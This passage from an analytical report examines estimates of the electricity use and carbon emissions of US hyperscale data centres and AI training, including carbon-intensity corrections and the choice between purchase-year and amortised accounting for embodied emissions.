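This method needs no assumptions about server type or lifespan. It doesn't need PUE because the capacity already covers cooling and other overhead. Nearly all the uncertainty about these sites' electricity use comes from the load factor, which Guidi and colleagues could not observe. They based the central value on simulations of power flows and checked it against estimates of PUE by climate. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), attributed at least 2.10% of US electricity to the same 403 sites, compared with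 1.8% in the later central case. The higher share corresponds to a load factor of about two-thirds.

The Berkeley report projected electricity use of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which equals an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. Assuming a load factor of 50%, it converted this draw into 74 to 132 GW of capacity.

A load factor of 50–60% may not suit every site. The Brookhaven server averaged 76% of its rating in heavy training, so a campus that trains models around the clock could run well above the average for mixed sites. A 1 GW campus would use 5.1 TWh a year at 58% and 6.7 TWh at 76%.

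Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI from other work, so their total covers both. It also leaves out the 272 sites on the original list that they could not measure. They use the IEA's report to derive a figure of roughly 120 TWh for all US hyperscale data centres in 2024, and their sample would account for 56–82% of that.

Reports often confuse terawatts, which measure power, with terawatt-hours, which measure energy. For example, *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* (Kobie, 2026) gives the study's result as 68 to 99 terawatts instead of terawatt-hours. Even 68 terawatts would be many times the average electrical power used by the whole world.

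### From electricity to emissions

The Guidi study also shows that an emissions total can change substantially while the electricity estimate stays the same. The June 2026 preprint put the sites' emissions at 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2, with a central value of 45 million. For the version published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, Kobie reports 25.7 million tonnes from the same range of electricity use. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives that figure alongside the central electricity estimate of 82 TWh.

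The carbon intensity must therefore have fallen from 545 to about 313 g/kWh. The preprint's own fuel mix, with 15% of the electricity from coal and 38% from natural gas, supports the lower value. At typical rates of about 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 420 g/kWh for gas, that mix would emit roughly 310 g/kWh.

The likely cause is that the preprint used "combustion" intensities, the term it applies to its regional values. These cover only power plants that burn fuel, so they are too high for electricity that is 46% nuclear and renewable. Their use would also explain the preprint's figure of 440 g/kWh for Oregon, where hydropower is plentiful. The correction reverses one of the preprint's findings. At the preprint's 545 g/kWh, the sites' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average of 370 g/kWh, but at the corrected 313 g/kWh it is about 15% less carbon-intensive.

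The next table compares the carbon intensities implied by several totals. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* uses location-based emissions. The United Nations University projection comes from *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Electricity | Emissions | Implied carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, middle scenario | US AI servers, average year 2024–2030 | 174 TWh | 26.8 Mt | 154 g/kWh |
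| Guidi and colleagues, preprint | 403 US sites, 2024–2025 | 82 TWh | 45 Mt | 545 g/kWh |
| Guidi and colleagues, published version | The same sites | 82 TWh | 25.7 Mt | 313 g/kWh |
| Öko-Institut | All data centres, 2025 | at least 485 TWh | at least 170 Mt | 350 g/kWh |
| United Nations University | All data centres, 2030 | 935 TWh | 399 Mt | 427 g/kWh |

(Mt = million tonnes.)

The preprint reports higher emissions than Xiao and colleagues' middle scenario, from less than half the electricity. Xiao and colleagues used a low carbon intensity from a model of the future US grid that includes support for clean power under the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress has since cut back. At the 2023 average of 370 g/kWh, their middle scenario would cause 64 million tonnes of emissions a year instead of 27 million. In their own test, a less favourable grid raises emissions by only 20%. They found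 that location matters much more, with emissions 49% lower if companies choose the best places for their servers and 90% higher if they choose the worst.

Totals for all data centres are also a poor substitute for totals for AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects estimates for data centres worldwide around 2020, which range from 38 to 330 million tonnes of CO2 depending on their boundaries and whether they include manufacturing. It then uses 220 million tonnes from this range as the AI sector's starting emissions. That is nearly three times the top of de Vries-Gao's range for AI five years later, after a period of rapid growth. A projection that starts this high is likely to overstate AI's emissions in the projection's early years.

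### Booking manufacturing in the year of purchase

Some inventories, such as Google's corporate report, count a server's manufacturing emissions in full in the year of purchase instead of spreading them over its life. For a single cluster, the choice affects only when the emissions are counted. *Green500* (2026) estimates the embodied emissions of Kuma, a cluster of 80 H100 servers, at 387 tonnes of CO2e, including its network, storage and spare parts. Purchase-year accounting puts all 387 tonnes in the first year, while spreading them over the planned six-year life gives about 65 tonnes a year.

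For a growing fleet, purchase-year accounting gives a higher figure every year than spreading emissions over the servers' lifespan, because spreading counts most of the emissions from recent, larger purchases in later years. The table uses the running example's 5.43 tonnes per server and again assumes 100,000 shipments in the latest year.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Counted in the year of purchase | Spread over 4 years | Spread over 6 years |
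|---|---|---|---|
| None | 543,000 t | 543,000 t | 543,000 t |
| 20% | 543,000 t | 422,000 t | 361,000 t |
| 50% | 543,000 t | 327,000 t | 248,000 t |
| 100% | 543,000 t | 255,000 t | 178,000 t |

If shipments double every year, counting all of a server's manufacturing emissions in the year it is bought gives an annual manufacturing total 2.1 times as high as spreading them over four years, and three times as high as spreading them over six. Compared with spreading over four years, it raises manufacturing's share of the fleet's emissions from 5% to 10% on the average US grid, and from 33% to 52% in France.

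The gap widens if newer servers have a higher embodied impact. Morand and colleagues found that the graphics cards used to train AI models have become more carbon-intensive to make. If the impact per server rises by 20% a year while shipments double each year, counting all the emissions in the year of purchase gives 2.4 times the figure obtained by spreading them over four years, compared with 2.1 times if the impact per server stays constant. Spreading the emissions but applying the newest server's impact to the whole fleet would overstate the result by 13%.

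Counting manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase suits a yearly inventory because it more closely matches when the gases enter the atmosphere. Spreading them over the hardware's lifespan suits the footprint of a service because it assigns each year only the share of the hardware that the year's work uses up. When purchases slow, purchase-year figures fall below the spread ones, and a company that has only stopped expanding could appear to have cut its manufacturing emissions sharply.

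*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, spreads embodied impacts over the fleet. Its assumption about how quickly companies build up that fleet therefore changes the purchase schedule but none of the environmental results. If the study instead counted embodied impacts in the year of purchase, the same assumption would change the emissions reported for every year.

The insurer Allianz expects manufacturing to make up a larger share of AI's footprint as grids get cleaner. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* attributes more than 70% of today's footprint to purchased electricity, which leaves up to 30% for other sources. With ambitious decarbonisation, electricity's share would fall to around half by 2030, and the embodied emissions of servers, chips and infrastructure would approach half. Even today's 30% is well above the 5% for manufacturing in the running example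 on the US grid. Allianz's wider boundary probably explains part of the difference. Counting all manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase would also raise manufacturing's share during rapid growth.

### Twelve years of model training

Morand and colleagues studied growth by estimating the impact of individual training runs. They found enough information for 234 of the 897 notable AI systems in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Those 234 systems were released between 2013 and 2025.

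For 131 systems, they multiplied the training time by the number of graphics cards. For the other 103, they had to work back from the number of arithmetic operations:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (the card's peak speed × 0.27)

The 0.27 in this formula is the average share of peak speed that the cards reach. The researchers derived it from systems for which they could use both methods. If a model actually ran at 40% of peak, the formula would overstate its GPU-hours by almost half.

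They then applied the cards' rated power, a PUE based on the training date and, where they did not know the location, the average electricity mix of the developer's country. These shortcuts can produce large errors for single models. For BLOOM, they estimated 220 tonnes of CO2e, more than four times the 50.5 tonnes that Luccioni and colleagues calculated, mainly because of the location and electricity mix they assumed.

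Electricity use, carbon emissions and metal depletion all grew exponentially over the period, even though the cards became much more efficient. This trend is more reliable than the individual values, because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Only an error that changes over time would distort the trend, for example if recent training runs achieve a higher share of peak speed than older ones.

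Manufacturing accounts for 12–58% of the carbon footprint of these training runs. The paper's text puts the typical share at about a third, but the median in its table is 23%.

The researchers also simulated electricity whose carbon intensity falls by 25% every year from 2019. In this scenario, emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by more than 80% by 2025, but the carbon footprint of new models still rose. They interpret this as a sign of a rebound effect, in which developers use efficiency gains to train larger models. The data fit that explanation but can't prove it, because developers might have built larger models without the gains.

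These estimates cannot be added up to a national or global total because they cover only the final training of well-documented models. They leave out experiments, inference and the many systems with too little published data. The study's estimate for GPT-4's final training is 32.8 GWh and about 15,000 tonnes of CO2e. The 403 US data centres in the Guidi study use about 2,500 times that much electricity in a year.
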